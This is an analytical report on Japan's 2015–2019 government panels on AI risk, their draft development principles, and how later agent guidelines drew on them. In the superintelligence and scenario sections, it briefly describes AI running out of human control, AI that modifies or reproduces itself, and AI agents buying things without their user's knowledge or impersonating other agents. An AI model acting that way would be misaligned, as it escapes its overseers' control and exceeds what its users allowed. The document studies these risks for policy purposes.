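# Japan's government panels on AI risk, 2015 to 2019, and their influence on the OECD AI Principles

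## Ministries, panels and international bodies from 2015 to 2019

Between 2015 and 2019, the Japanese government convened expert panels on the risks of artificial intelligence and what its builders and users should do about them. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) ran most of them. Because the ministry oversees telecommunications, its panels treated AI as something that people would use over a network and that would connect to other AI. They used the term "AI networking" to mean the building and spread of information networks that include AI systems as components. They wanted AI networking to produce what they called the Wisdom Network Society, in which people use connected AI under their own direction.

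In April 2016 Japan presented eight draft principles for AI developers to G7 ministers at Takamatsu. In May 2019 the OECD adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, whose core is the OECD AI Principles.

### Deep learning and the growth strategy

The technical advance that prompted the panels was deep learning, a method in which a neural network learns for itself which features of its data matter. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, explained it to the first panel, the 2015 study group, on 6 February 2015. According to the communications ministry's minutes of the study group's first meeting (2015), Matsuo called deep learning the field's breakthrough of the past fifty years and sorted AI into four levels. A thermostat is on the first level. The second consists of programs with a very large stock of responses, such as those that play Japanese chess. Systems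 on the third level learn from data which response fits, and those on the fourth also learn the features, which engineers had previously chosen by hand. Google, Facebook and Baidu were each investing tens of billions of yen.

Much of the discussion that followed was about Japan's position. One member had expected Japan, as a manufacturing country, to do well once the internet reached physical goods, but saw it falling behind there too. Another pointed out that Japan's economy had stagnated for twenty years while technology advanced rapidly.

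In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat a top South Korean professional at the board game Go by four games to one. The match made AI front-page news a few weeks before the Takamatsu meeting, but it cannot have been the reason for the ministry's work, since the second panel had already been sitting for a month. Matsuo began a business lecture with the match in November 2016, and the lecture was printed as Matsuo (2016), *The Accelerating Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Industry and Society*.

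Economic policy moved in the same direction. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government adopted a revised growth strategy on 30 June 2015, the day the study group published its report. Official slides hosted by CIAJ, a communications industry trade association, show that the strategy included a passage on a coming "fourth industrial revolution". In *Towards a GDP of 600 Trillion Yen* (2016), Yuko Harayama, a full-time member of the government's main science policy council, described the working-age population as a constraint on growth and the fourth industrial revolution as part of the answer.

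The communications ministry's second panel put the direct economic effect of AI networking in Japan at 121 trillion yen a year by 2045 in its interim report, *The Wisdom Network Society Opened Up by AI Networking* (2016). This figure covers extra output from greater efficiency and from more valuable products and services. The expected gains included cheaper travel in driverless taxis and buses, more small loans through financial technology, and more spending on matters of taste as recommendations improved. Knock-on effects, such as growth in regional economies and leisure, would add to this total.

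The figure covers connected devices, big data and robots as well as AI, and it measures output or market size, so it cannot be read as a fifth of the 600 trillion yen GDP target. At the panel's first meeting, Masazumi Wakatabe, one of its economists, argued that the relation between technical innovation and growth is hard to test empirically. He worried that information technology's contribution had fallen after rising between about 1994 and 2004. But he accepted that the effects could take a long time to appear, citing the historian Paul David's finding that the internal combustion engine took thirty or forty years to change society.

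### What an advisory panel can do

A Japanese ministry can consult outsiders through a statutory council or a consultative meeting. A statutory council (*shingikai*) is created by law, has a legal remit and gives formal opinions. These opinions are only advisory, because the *Guideline on the Operation of Councils* leaves final policy decisions to the Cabinet or the responsible minister. A consultative meeting (*kondankai*) has no such legal basis. A minister or senior official invites the same group of experts to meet several times.

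The rules for statutory councils and informal consultative meetings date from a reform of April 1999. The Cabinet's *Basic Plan for the Rationalisation of Councils* (1999) reduced the number of statutory councils, partly because critics saw them as cover for decisions that officials had already made. An annex to the plan, the *Guideline on Holding Consultative Meetings*, bars ministries from basing a consultative meeting on an ordinance, describing it as "established", or calling it a council or committee. Ministries also may not give the meeting voting rules or label the opinions they collect in a way that suggests a collective conclusion. Senior officials of all ministries reaffirmed the distinction between the two types in the Ministry of Justice's *On the Operation of Councils and Consultative Meetings* (2024).

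The AI panels were informal. The communications ministry's draft terms of reference for the second panel describe it as a meeting held by the director of the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, the ministry's research arm. The director chose the chair and the adviser in advance. Sessions were open to the public unless the chair decided otherwise, and the institute's research department served as secretariat. The terms contain no voting procedure.

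The panels' reports therefore bound nobody, including the ministry, and could have an effect only if someone with authority acted on them. According to the communications ministry's minutes of the second panel's first meeting (2016), a junior minister, Keiichi Koshimizu, named two places where that might happen: the government's growth strategy, through a statutory council, and the G7 ministers' meeting in April. The statutory route was in use within weeks. The ministry's minutes of a technical subcommittee (2016) list a report on the panel's work on 26 April, three days before the G7 ministers met in Takamatsu.

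Critics of the system doubt that the experts contribute much. SGI's *Executive Capacity*, part of an international comparison of governments, concludes that whether Japanese advisory bodies shape policy or merely legitimize existing plans probably varies from case to case. In this case the evidence is mixed. At the first meeting, before any member had given a presentation, the secretariat presented papers on the desired society, the effects and risks of the technology, and the tasks ahead, and the list of tasks already included principles for research and development. The idea of having principles thus came from officials. Their content was more open, as the secretariat asked members what the principles should contain, who should set them and by what process.

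### The panels in order

| Panel | Convened by | Period | Chair | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 study group | Communications ministry | February to June 2015 | Jun Murai | Report 2015 |
| Networking panel | Communications ministry | February to June 2016 | Osamu Sudo | Eight draft principles |
| Advisory board on AI and human society | Cabinet Office | May 2016 to 2017 | Yuko Harayama | Report on ethical, legal and social questions |
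| Network society conference | Communications ministry | From October 2016 | Osamu Sudo | Guidelines of 2017 and 2019 |
| Council on human-centric AI | Cabinet Office | 2018 to 2019 | Osamu Sudo | Social principles of 2019 |

The 2015 study group was small and had a strong business presence. Its members included Murai, a computer scientist at Keio University, and researchers in AI, cognitive psychology and economics. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' papers for the third meeting (2015) list the presidents of NTT Data and of Intel's Japanese company as speakers. The ministry's *Report 2015* (2015), the English abstract of the group's findings, ends by calling on the world's nations to begin studying the effects and risks of intelligent information technology at once.

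The ministry gave that recommendation as its reason for convening the next panel on 2 February 2016. The panel's official name was the Conference on Assessing the Impact of Increasing Intelligence in ICT. At the first meeting, Sudo, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, proposed a shorter name, the Conference on Networking among AIs. This report calls it the networking panel. The membership list of April 2016 has 36 names, including engineers and computer scientists, several economists, the philosopher Minao Kukita, and a large group of lawyers, some of whom specialized in constitutional and criminal law. The list has no company executives, though two members held posts at the ministry's own institute.

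Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, the deputy chair, approached the subject through product liability. At the first meeting, Hirano observed that cars kill people every day, yet the law does not treat cars in general as defective products, presumably because society has tacitly decided that their convenience outweighs the danger. A new kind of robot would not get the same allowance and might lose public acceptance after one accident.

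The panel published its interim report on 15 April, ten weeks after its first meeting and two weeks before the Takamatsu meeting. The report described four stages of AI networking, from AI that works alone to the coexistence of people and AI networks. It also set out fourteen tasks, the first of which was to draft principles for research and development.

In October 2016 the communications ministry reorganised the panel as the Conference toward AI Network Society, again under Sudo. The ministry's draft terms of reference show that business was now well represented, with the 31 members including the presidents or chairmen of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, the AI company Preferred Networks, and the Japanese arms of Microsoft and IBM. Other ministries sent observers. Hirano led a subcommittee on development principles, and Hideaki Shiroyama, a University of Tokyo professor, led one on assessing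 impacts. By December 2017, according to the ministry's *Promotion of AI Networking* (2017), a Google policy director and officers of two national women's and consumer organisations had joined. Masaki Fukuda, who had headed the networking panel's secretariat as a ministry official and was now a law professor at Osaka University, had also joined.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, ran its own panels alongside these. Its advisory board on AI and human society worked under the minister for science and technology policy and concentrated on technology that was close to being used. In slides for a British and Japanese meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Harayama, 2016), the chair excluded "science fiction" and proposed reasoning from cases such as self-driving cars. The board could draw on the networking panel's work, which was on the agenda for its first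 meeting on 30 May 2016 (Cabinet Office notice, 2016). By its sixth meeting, the board was discussing a draft report (Cabinet Office minutes, 2017).

The council on human-centric AI came later and was closer to political authority. It began in 2018 as a review council, and Maruyama, in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, counts eight sessions that year. In February 2019 the government reconstituted it with 25 members, including a Toyota manager, a board member of the Japan Medical Association and, as vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory. The founding decision, appended to the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, directed the council to propose its text to the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of ministers. That body adopted the principles in 2019. No report from the communications ministry's panels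 received that kind of endorsement.

The panels' memberships overlapped. Matsuo belonged to all five, and eleven of the 25 members of the human-centric council were on the network society conference's list of December 2017. Agreement among the panels is therefore weak evidence that they reached the same view independently.

### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its declarations carry only political weight. The presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it hosts the meetings and largely sets their agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2016, so its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, chaired a meeting of G7 information ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April.

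The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had 36 member countries when it adopted the AI Principles. Unlike the G7, it has a large permanent staff who compare national policies and help governments draft common standards.

A recommendation of the OECD's governing Council is not legally binding, but members adopt it by consensus and are expected to do their best to follow it. Countries outside the OECD may also sign up. Legislators can borrow its wording, and OECD committees can report on how far governments have acted on it.

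### The eight principles of April 2016

Japan's delegation gave the other ministers a one-page handout in English, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The page named the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as points of reference, and listed eight principles for the research and development of AI that would form part of a network:

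1. Transparency: make sure that people can explain and verify what the AI network system does.
2. User assistance: take care that the system helps its users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
3. Controllability: make sure that humans can control the system.
4. Security: make sure that the system is robust and dependable.
5. Safety: take care that the system does not endanger the life or body of users or third parties.
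6. Privacy: take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
7. Ethics: respect human dignity and the autonomy of individuals in research and development.
8. Accountability: researchers and developers should answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

The list was a draft, and the interim report asked for regular review as the technology advanced and risks appeared. On 28 July 2017, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) announced the conference's draft guidelines for developers, which had nine principles. The added principle, "collaboration", concerns the ability of AI systems to connect and work with one another. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a ministry official's presentation to an international forum, describes the guidelines as "non-binding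 soft law", meaning rules that are meant to shape conduct but carry no legal penalty. The conference later wrote a separate set of ten principles for people and organisations that use AI.

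## Risk from connecting AI systems to one another

The networking panel limited its eight principles to networked AI because it expected the major change to come when AI systems began to work with each other and with people. On this view, a government that wants to prevent harm should examine the network before the machines and programs in it.

The argument for this view is that companies will connect their AI systems whether or not anyone has studied the effects, because a system that can draw on what others have sensed or learned makes better predictions than one that works alone. Connecting systems also produces behaviour that nobody designed. A manufacturer can test a robot before selling it, but not with every system it will later interact with, some of which do not exist yet. Two systems may each work as intended and still cause an accident through what they pass to each other. Safety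 rules that deal with one product at a time would not address this risk.

Takafumi Nakanishi of the International University of Japan, a member of the panel, submitted a paper on unintended events that could result from the rise of many different kinds of AI. The panel drew on the paper in its April 2016 interim report, proposing that developers assess the risk that a mixture of AI systems on one network would stop the whole network from working normally.

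### The four stages of AI networking

The panel adapted its four stages from the 2015 study group, which had used them to describe the growing intelligence of information technology in general.

At stage one, an AI system may use the internet but does not cooperate with other AI systems. The panel's examples in the interim report were searches of case law and medical cases, screening by insurers, and identity checks at banks. The panel thought AI was already beginning to surpass people in knowledge and speed of search in narrow fields like these.

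At the second stage, AI systems coordinate with one another. A self-driving car might exchange data with sensors on utility poles and with nearby servers, so that the cars behind it receive road conditions in real time. The panel expected that, in the longer run, links would form across industries and AI systems would automatically exchange what they had learned. It also expected AI that would bring together several specialized systems.

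Stage three extends human abilities. Sensors would sharpen people's senses, and powered devices would strengthen their bodies. The panel also expected computers to decode brain activity and present it back to the person, which would join human awareness directly to information on the network. People would be connected all the time and would use the network to think and act as well as to look things up.

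Humans and AI networks coexist at stage four, when almost everyone depends on the network in daily life. The panel compared the network to air, a capable butler, and a friend or relative who shares one's joys and troubles.

The panel described this progress as continuous and its forecasts as provisional. In September 2014, experts had expected self-driving and similar abilities in about 2020, but by December 2015 these already seemed very close.

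### The ten types of risk

The panel defined a risk of AI networking as a harmful effect that society should prevent, judged by the panel's own view of a desirable society. It sorted the risks into ten types. Four concern function, where the network does not properly do what people expect, and six concern rights, where it damages legally protected interests. The panel accepted that the two groups overlap, since an accident, for example, can involve both a fault and an injury.

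The table's examples come from the ministry's outline of the interim report. The last column shows where the panel placed two scenarios for each type in June 2016, according to the ministry's outline of the final report.

| Type of risk | Examples | Stage forecast in April | Stages of the June scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Function* | | | |
| Security | Hacking, including attacks that the victim never notices | 1 | 1 and 2 |
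| Network faults | Unintended events when many kinds of AI share a network; data lost from the cloud | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Opacity | Algorithms so obscure that people cannot properly control the system | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Loss of control | A runaway system; superintelligence | 4 | 1 and 1 |
| *Rights* | | | |
| Accidents | Harm from the decisions of self-driving cars or robots | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Crime | Malicious software that uses AI; terrorists with autonomous weapons | 1 | 1 and 3 |
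| Consumers | Harm to consumers, young people or the elderly from improper use | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Privacy | Inferences about a person's beliefs, health or future conduct | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Dignity and autonomy | Hidden manipulation of people's decisions | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Democracy | Manipulation of voting; unclear responsibility when a state governs with AI | 4 | 1 and 4 |

In April, the panel expected six of the ten types of risk to appear while AI systems still worked alone. Linking the systems would add one new type, network faults, and worsen five of the six, all except opacity. Privacy risks would grow again at stage three, once the network could access data from the brain. This detailed forecast is more modest than the panel's general view because it expects links between AI systems mostly to worsen dangers that exist without them.

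### The scenario method

Regulators often estimate a risk from past cases. The panel argued that AI networking would create new risks faster than experience could accumulate, leaving officials no record from which to estimate likelihood or damage. It proposed that officials imagine several scenarios and prepare to respond quickly to whatever happened. It also doubted that regulation alone could deal with risks officials cannot foresee, and suggested combining it with economic incentives, public information and self-regulation.

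The panel tried the method in its final report, *The Effects and Risks of AI Networking* (June 2016). It wrote 20 scenarios, two for each type of risk, with particular help from Nakanishi and three other members. All the scenarios involve robots, including self-driving cars. The panel chose robots because it expected their use to spread rapidly and because people can easily picture what a physical machine might do.

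For each scenario, the panel predicted the timing, usually by stage, and rated the likelihood from low to high and the damage from small to large. Where it could not judge, it wrote "uncertain". It also listed secondary risks, meaning further harms that the first might set off. The plan for dealing with each scenario had three parts, which Japan's food safety authorities also use:

- Assessment: what someone needs to find out about the risk.
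- Management: what someone should do about it.
- Communication: what to tell users and the public, and how to hear from them.

Ten of the scenarios fall at stage one, seven at stage two, two at stage three and one at stage four. In one stage-three scenario, a criminal takes over an AI system linked to another person's brain and commits a crime through that person. In the other, a robot recreates someone who has died. At stage four, robots that their owners have abandoned band together and demand the right to vote.

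Four types of risk appear earlier in these scenarios than in the April forecast: network faults, loss of control, risks to dignity and autonomy, and risks to democracy. Risks to democracy moved from stage four to stage one because the panel considered that foreigners could "enter" Japan through remotely operated robots and so avoid immigration control. The panel drew attention to loss of control, which it now expected on a small scale from the start.

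Because the panel chose robots, its 20 cases left out automated share trading and lending, which need no robot and which the panel expected to be common by about 2030. It had selected the cases partly because they were easy to picture, although its interim report had warned that non-specialists overrate such dangers. The network society conference later widened the method, with scenarios covering ten areas of use, including lending, farming, education and disaster response, according to its *Report 2017 (Draft)* (2017).

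### One scenario in full

The panel's clearest example of a network failure is in the accident category. In this example, self-driving cars share false information over a network, or react to one another in a way that magnifies an error. The traffic system then stops working, and accidents follow.

In the outline of the June report, the panel placed this scenario at stage two, with low likelihood and large damage. It listed network faults and security as the secondary risks. The assessment would cover how a network malfunction could paralyse traffic. To manage the risk, the panel proposed preparing to operate manually if the system went down. Communication would mean telling people in advance what to do in a breakdown and keeping track of the system's state.

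Most of this plan concerns what to do after traffic has stopped. The panel did not propose that cars check a message against their own sensors, or that anyone limit how many cars act on the same message. The plan also relies on manual operation as a fallback. If that means people taking the wheel, it will work less well the longer they have relied on the cars. Two of the panel's other scenarios describe similar problems with self-driving cars that need a person to take over in an emergency. In one, the driver has let go of the wheel, and in the other, the driver may have lost the skill to intervene.

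### How linking changes the ratings

For six types of risk, the panel wrote one scenario at stage one and another at stage two. Comparing them shows what the panel expected to change when AI systems were linked. The ratings in brackets give likelihood first and damage second.

| Type of risk | Stage one: AI works alone | Stage two: AI systems coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Security | An attacker takes over a robot (high, medium) | An attacker takes over a cloud service that robots use (high, large) |
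| Network faults | A delay or outage stops a robot or makes it act unexpectedly (high, medium) | Modules connect in a way nobody foresaw, and a robot acts unexpectedly (low, large) |
| Opacity | A poor interface hides why a robot acted (high, small) | Several AI systems operate one robot, and nobody can trace its reasons (medium, large) |
| Accidents | A driver has let go of the wheel and cannot respond in time (medium, medium) | Cars share false information and traffic seizes up (low, large) |
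| Consumers | An owner fails to update a robot dog, and burglars use it through a virus (high, medium) | The company behind a robot dog's singing goes bankrupt, and the silence harms its elderly owner's health (medium, medium) |
| Privacy | A robot's profile of someone's health spreads, and may be wrong (uncertain, uncertain) | A robot passes on a conversation, and a drone delivers unwanted goods with no proper way to correct the error (medium, medium) |

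In the first four rows, the panel's damage rating rises to large once AI systems coordinate, and in three of those rows its likelihood rating falls. The panel thus expected failures among linked systems to be less common but more serious than failures of single machines. Across the full set, it rated the damage as large in five of the seven stage-two scenarios, compared with one of the ten at stage one.

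In the scenarios, "the network" also refers to several different things. The robot dog falls silent because its owner depends on a distant company, and the panel proposed letting owners move their data to another service. The unwanted deliveries come from two machines that work together too readily, and the panel proposed a complaints desk and limits on robot and drone access to the home.

The ratings are the judgement of experts who had almost no cases to work from, so they show only what the panel believed about linked systems.

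### How failures spread

The panel concluded from the scenarios in its June report that a security breach, an accident or a loss of control in one networked AI system or robot may spread to others on the network. Dealing with one machine at a time would then not be enough, and someone would have to act across the whole network.

The scenarios describe several ways that connecting AI systems could cause harm. Many robots may rely on one cloud service, so that a single attack reaches them all. Cars may act on false reports from other cars. A robot may also stop doing a job that other machines depend on.

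The analysis supports the finding less strongly than the panel suggested when it wrote that the analysis had made the danger "clear". Seventeen of the 20 scenarios have a secondary risk, but in most of them one kind of harm leads to another, as when hacking leads to a loss of privacy. Only one of the secondary risks, for a robot whose basic software an attacker has hijacked, is a failure that spreads from one robot to others. The finding is a reasonable inference about how networks behave, but the panel had not observed such a failure in AI systems and did not estimate how far or how fast one might spread.

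A year later, in its 2017 draft report, the network society conference called for research on AI that could monitor other AI systems, issue warnings, and stop, disconnect or repair a faulty system. The monitoring system would itself be an AI system on the network, so it could also fail or be attacked.

### The principle of collaboration

The conference added the principle of collaboration in 2017 and put it first in the list for developers. In the draft of June 2017, it asked developers to pay attention to the interconnection and interoperability of their systems. Interconnection means that a system can link to others, and interoperability means that the linked systems can work together, for instance because they use the same data formats.

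The conference suggested four ways to achieve this:

- Developers should cooperate in sharing relevant information.
- They should follow international standards.
- They should adopt standard data formats and open up their interfaces and protocols, the rules by which systems exchange messages.
- Owners of patents that a standard requires should license them openly and fairly.

All four make connection easier, although the theory they respond to treats connections as a source of danger. This is partly because the idea of cooperation between AI systems came from a concern about fair competition. In its list of tasks for June 2016, the networking panel had separated such cooperation from a larger task on that subject. It wanted to know which parts of AI systems needed common standards, and whether formal bodies or the market should set them. Without such standards, a company that controlled a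 popular AI network could shut out its rivals.

Common standards can also improve safety, because engineers can test exchanges between systems that use a known message format and investigate them after an accident. Standards cannot, however, give the systems the same goals. The conference acknowledged this in the same draft, observing that old and new AI systems, or systems with competing or opposed purposes, would share networks and need to negotiate with each other. It also worried that if competing companies let AI set their prices, the programs might in effect coordinate and raise prices together.

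Japanese industry began working on the negotiation problem in 2016, when the Council on Competitiveness-Nippon, a private association that proposes science and innovation policy, started a project on coordinating the behaviour of autonomous AI systems. According to the networking panel's June report, companies, academics and officials held the project's first meeting on 23 May, and the project would run for two years, with an interim report due in September and a fuller one in January 2017.

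The project shows that people outside the ministry thought the problem was worth two years' work. But it supports the panel's theory only weakly, because it began five weeks after the panel published its interim report, and by June 2017 the council was an observer at the ministry's conference.

### Whether the ministry found what it was looking for

The panel may have found risk in networks because the ministry was responsible for networks. The order of events supports this suspicion, since members agreed at their first meeting to concentrate on AI networking, before they had analysed any risks.

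The panel's definitions also favoured its conclusion. In a footnote to the interim report, it acknowledged that some AI works without a network, but it chose "for convenience" to treat AI in general as a component of AI networks, because most of these systems could already be connected and people would gradually connect them. Even AI at stage one counted as part of an AI network if it used the internet. Under definitions this broad, almost any harm from AI counts as a risk of AI networking. The panel's list of tasks included better Wi-Fi, mobile and fibre networks, which a telecommunications ministry would have wanted anyway.

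The scenarios are a fairer test, because the panel could have placed them all at stage two or later. It placed half of them at stage one. At least five of those ten do need some connection, such as the robot dog with a virus or the robot that a foreigner operates from abroad. Others need none, such as the driver who lets go of the wheel in a car with no link to other cars, or the fraudster who sends a friendly-looking robot to collect money from a victim. The panel's work therefore supports the claim that links add to risk and can make failures worse, but not the stronger claim that most of the risk lies in the network.

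The ministry's interest in networks explains why its panel studied the risk from connecting AI systems, but not whether that risk was real. A better test is whether the same problems came up once companies had AI systems that act on their own and work in groups. Japan's recent revision of its guidelines for business partly answers this.

The communications ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (the economy ministry) published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. *AI Guidelines for Business: Outline of Version 1.0* (2024) explains that the text merged the conference's 2017 and 2019 guidelines with the economy ministry's 2022 guidelines. Version 1.1, of March 2025, did not define an AI agent and dealt with the risks of agents only in a footnote.

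In October 2025, officials asked experts and companies what the next version should cover, and many said it should cover agents. One expert pointed out that an agent may buy or book things without its user's knowledge, especially when the user runs many agents at once. This concern closely resembles the 2016 scenario of the drone with the unwanted goods.

*Issues for the Update of the AI Guidelines for Business* (2025), a proposal by the secretariat of the conference's AI governance panel, defines an AI agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. It uses "agentic AI" for a system in which several agents make decisions and act. One agent may command others, or agents may cooperate as equals or compete.

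Several of the risks in the proposal arise between agents. One agent may impersonate another, false messages may disrupt cooperation between agents, and one malicious agent may make a whole group less safe. To address the risks of agentic AI, which companies were now selling, the secretariat suggested drawing on the principle of collaboration in the 2019 guidelines, part of the earlier work on networks.

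The proposed safeguards had changed more since 2017 than the description of the risk. In 2017, the conference had encouraged developers to make it easier to connect systems. The secretariat now proposed encrypting messages between systems, checking communication logs for anomalies and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions. It also advised users to keep outside connections to a minimum and to restrict links between agents.

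The ministries accepted only part of the proposal. In *Fiscal 2025 Revisions to the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), slides dated 12 March, they planned to define AI agents and add their risks, including unintended actions, more targets for attackers, and data leaks when an agent works with outside systems. They limited agentic AI to a footnote and a brief remark that it might amplify risks, and intended to add a definition and a fuller account of its risks from the following fiscal year, drawing on outside literature. The two ministries published version 1.2 of the guidelines on 31 March 2026, as Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) reported.

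Japan's authorities thus dealt first with single agents and their connections, and put off groups of agents, the case closest to the networking panel's central claim. They did not reach their view independently of the panel. According to a communications ministry paper of March 2026, Sudo still chaired the network society conference, with Hirano as his deputy, and the conference had to approve changes to the guidelines. The conference's *Summary of the 28th Meeting of the AI Governance Panel* (2025) records that Hirano also chaired the meeting that considered the secretariat's proposal, with Sudo present. The requests from other experts and the economy ministry's part in the revision carry more weight, and recent experiments on groups of AI agents provide independent evidence.

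## Controllability and the fear of superintelligence

The ministry took up loss of control, one of the networking panel's ten types of risk, before it took up the theory of networks. The 2015 study group began with the singularity, the point at which AI becomes able to improve itself and then advances faster than people can follow. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, had predicted in 2005 that AI would reach this point in 2045. A senior official spoke of the singularity in the opening remarks at the study group's first meeting and called for a fundamental debate about how people and machines could coexist, according to the ministry's minutes.

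The study group took its horizon from Kurzweil's date, looking thirty years ahead to 2045 in its full Japanese report, the communications ministry's *Report 2015 of the Study Group on the Future of Increasingly Intelligent ICT* (2015). The ministry kept roughly the same horizon for the networking panel. A ministry presentation of April 2016 gave the panel's purpose as preparing for AI networking with the 2040s in view.

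### Matsuo's argument

Yutaka Matsuo, who explained deep learning to the study group at that first meeting, also set out the reasoning behind the singularity. If an AI can build a successor even one per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor can do the same, and if this repeats endlessly, intelligence grows without limit.

Matsuo thought this reasoning conflated two abilities. A computer might reproduce nearly all of human intelligence and still be unable to redesign its own program. Matsuo saw a large gap between the two and found it hard to construct a scenario in which a computer produces something better than itself.

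Matsuo nevertheless told the same meeting that deep learning justified a return to the field's early hypothesis that machine intelligence could grow far beyond the human level. The more pressing matter was how people would use such intelligence. An army could use it, a single company could monopolise it, and it would affect competition between countries. Matsuo added in the discussion that a computer's level of intelligence is separate from whether it has the instincts and desires of a living thing.

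The minutes are a summary and give Matsuo's view of the gap without the technical reasons for it. Other members disagreed about the singularity. Nobuo Kawakami, chairman of the internet company Dwango, said that it would not come and did not need to. He argued that computers already surpassed people wherever data existed, and that Japan should worry about losing its best software engineers to foreign firms. Daisuke Okanohara of Preferred Networks thought that computers were becoming able to surpass people by one method or another. Hiroyuki Morikawa of the University of Tokyo wanted the group to discuss whether the singularity could happen at all, and recommended the history of the nuclear power debate as preparation.

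### The study group's verdict

In its June 2015 report, the group replaced Kurzweil's forecast with three questions: whether anyone could build an AI that completely surpassed human intelligence, when that might happen, and whether such an AI could reproduce itself.

Most members expected that by 2045 AI would be better than people at some things, but would not match them in abilities that depend on having a body and living in a society. Some thought that copying how the brain works in software might produce a superior intelligence. The group concluded that AI could possibly surpass humans over a longer period. Some programs could already partly reproduce themselves, and the program of a very advanced AI might do so too.

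The report also reproduced a chart, adapted from *Time* magazine, that helps explain why the members did not simply accept the 2045 date. The chart shows one personal computer matching a human being in 2029 and all of humanity in 2045, but it measures calculations per second. A computer can reach a given speed without having the abilities the members had in mind when they wrote of bodies and society.

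The group was certain that artificial intelligence with advanced powers of judgement and creation, possibly equal to those of humans, would arrive in the near future, and it considered this conclusion more important than any of these answers. It held that governments should plan for such systems whether or not a singularity followed, so it could make recommendations without settling the dispute among its members.

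The group recommended writing principles for research and development. It suggested as a model the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. It thought such general rules were insufficient, so it also proposed practical guidelines. Its first example was that humans should ultimately be able to control what an AI does. Controllability entered the ministry's work this way eight months before the networking panel met. The group also wanted research on the risk of an AI running out of control "for some reason", and noted that nobody had studied what might happen if an AI had a mind.

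### Who sets a machine's goals

Matsuo developed the point about desires in an essay appended to the report. The essay addressed whether AI can set its own goals, a question the study group had not discussed.

According to the essay, human goals, including social goals such as protecting relatives or winning recognition, come from the need of living things to survive and reproduce. Evolution has also made living things robust, because those that could not cope with changes in their surroundings died out. An AI has no such history. Its makers can give it any goal they like, and it may find better ways to reach that goal than a person would, but it works badly outside the task.

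Matsuo concluded from this that people would always supply the goals and AI the means. AI would remain a subsystem of human society and could never stand above it. As the technology improved, the choice of goals would matter more, including which values to put first when values conflicted.

The argument gives a reason to doubt that a machine will develop a will to survive merely by becoming more intelligent. But people can still specify a goal badly, so a machine may not pursue the goal its makers had in mind, and somebody could deliberately build a machine that tries to preserve itself. If the choice of goals matters more as AI improves, as Matsuo argued in his last point, mistakes in setting them also become more serious.

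### Loss of control at the last stage

The networking panel opened its interim report of April 2016 with the fears that AI's victories at Japanese chess and Go had raised. Some people, it wrote, expected AI to defeat humanity intellectually, take its jobs and rule over it. The panel replied that humans still design AI and AI networks, and still make the rules of the game. Because people could shape the new society for themselves, it argued, this was the time to work out guidelines for doing so.

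The reply is a good reason to act early, but it does not address the fear. The pessimists feared a future in which people no longer design AI systems, and the panel replied that people were designing them in 2016. An AI that modifies itself is partly its own designer, and later in the same report the panel itself asked developers to assess the risk that an AI would do this and then behave in ways nobody intended.

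The panel used "loss of control" to mean that human control of an AI network system becomes difficult or impossible. Its two examples were a runaway system and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence. It expected this risk to appear at the fourth and last stage of AI networking, when people live surrounded by the network. For that stage, it described a system with a high degree of autonomy in judgement and action running out of control.

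The panel also distinguished risks that experts can predict from risks that are uncertain. Accidents involving self-driving cars or drones are predictable because experts can estimate how often they will happen and how much harm they will do. The panel's example of an uncertain risk was humanity losing control of AI network systems.

This classification affected what the panel could recommend. One response to uncertain risks is the precautionary principle, which calls for preventive measures against serious or irreversible harm even without scientific proof that it will occur. The panel noted the principle's international support in environmental policy, as well as the objections that it has no settled definition and that preventing one risk may create another. The panel recommended further study of prevention but did not adopt the principle. For uncertain risks in general, it relied on its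 scenario method and a quick response. That approach suits recoverable failures better than a permanent loss of control, after which there might be no opportunity to respond.

### Hijacked robots and unskilled drivers

The panel wrote its scenarios two months later. The two about loss of control were both set in stage one, when each AI system still works alone, and neither involved superintelligence.

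In one scenario, an attacker takes over a robot's firmware, the built-in software that runs the machine, or installs an unauthorised update, and the robot behaves unexpectedly and nobody can control it. According to the ministry's outline of the June report, the panel rated the likelihood as low and the damage as large. It wanted an assessment of how dangerous a real takeover would be and of weaknesses in the updating process. The remedy was to disconnect the robot from the network, stop or restart it, and then restore it. The panel foresaw that the robot's work might be hard to replace in the meantime.

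The other scenario, which the panel expected in the 2020s, involves a car that drives itself but needs a person to take over in an emergency. The car malfunctions and the driver cannot intervene, either because the driver's skills have declined or because the controls also fail. The panel rated both likelihood and damage as medium. It proposed tests and courses to keep drivers' skills up, continued monitoring, and advice on what to do in an emergency.

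In April, the panel had been thinking of highly autonomous systems, and it now concluded that it had placed loss of control too late. It thought that local and small-scale losses of control could come much earlier, and that people who used AI in many settings needed to prepare for them promptly. "Small-scale" fits the car better than the hijacked robot, because the panel had just rated the damage from the robot as large and noted that the failure could spread to other robots.

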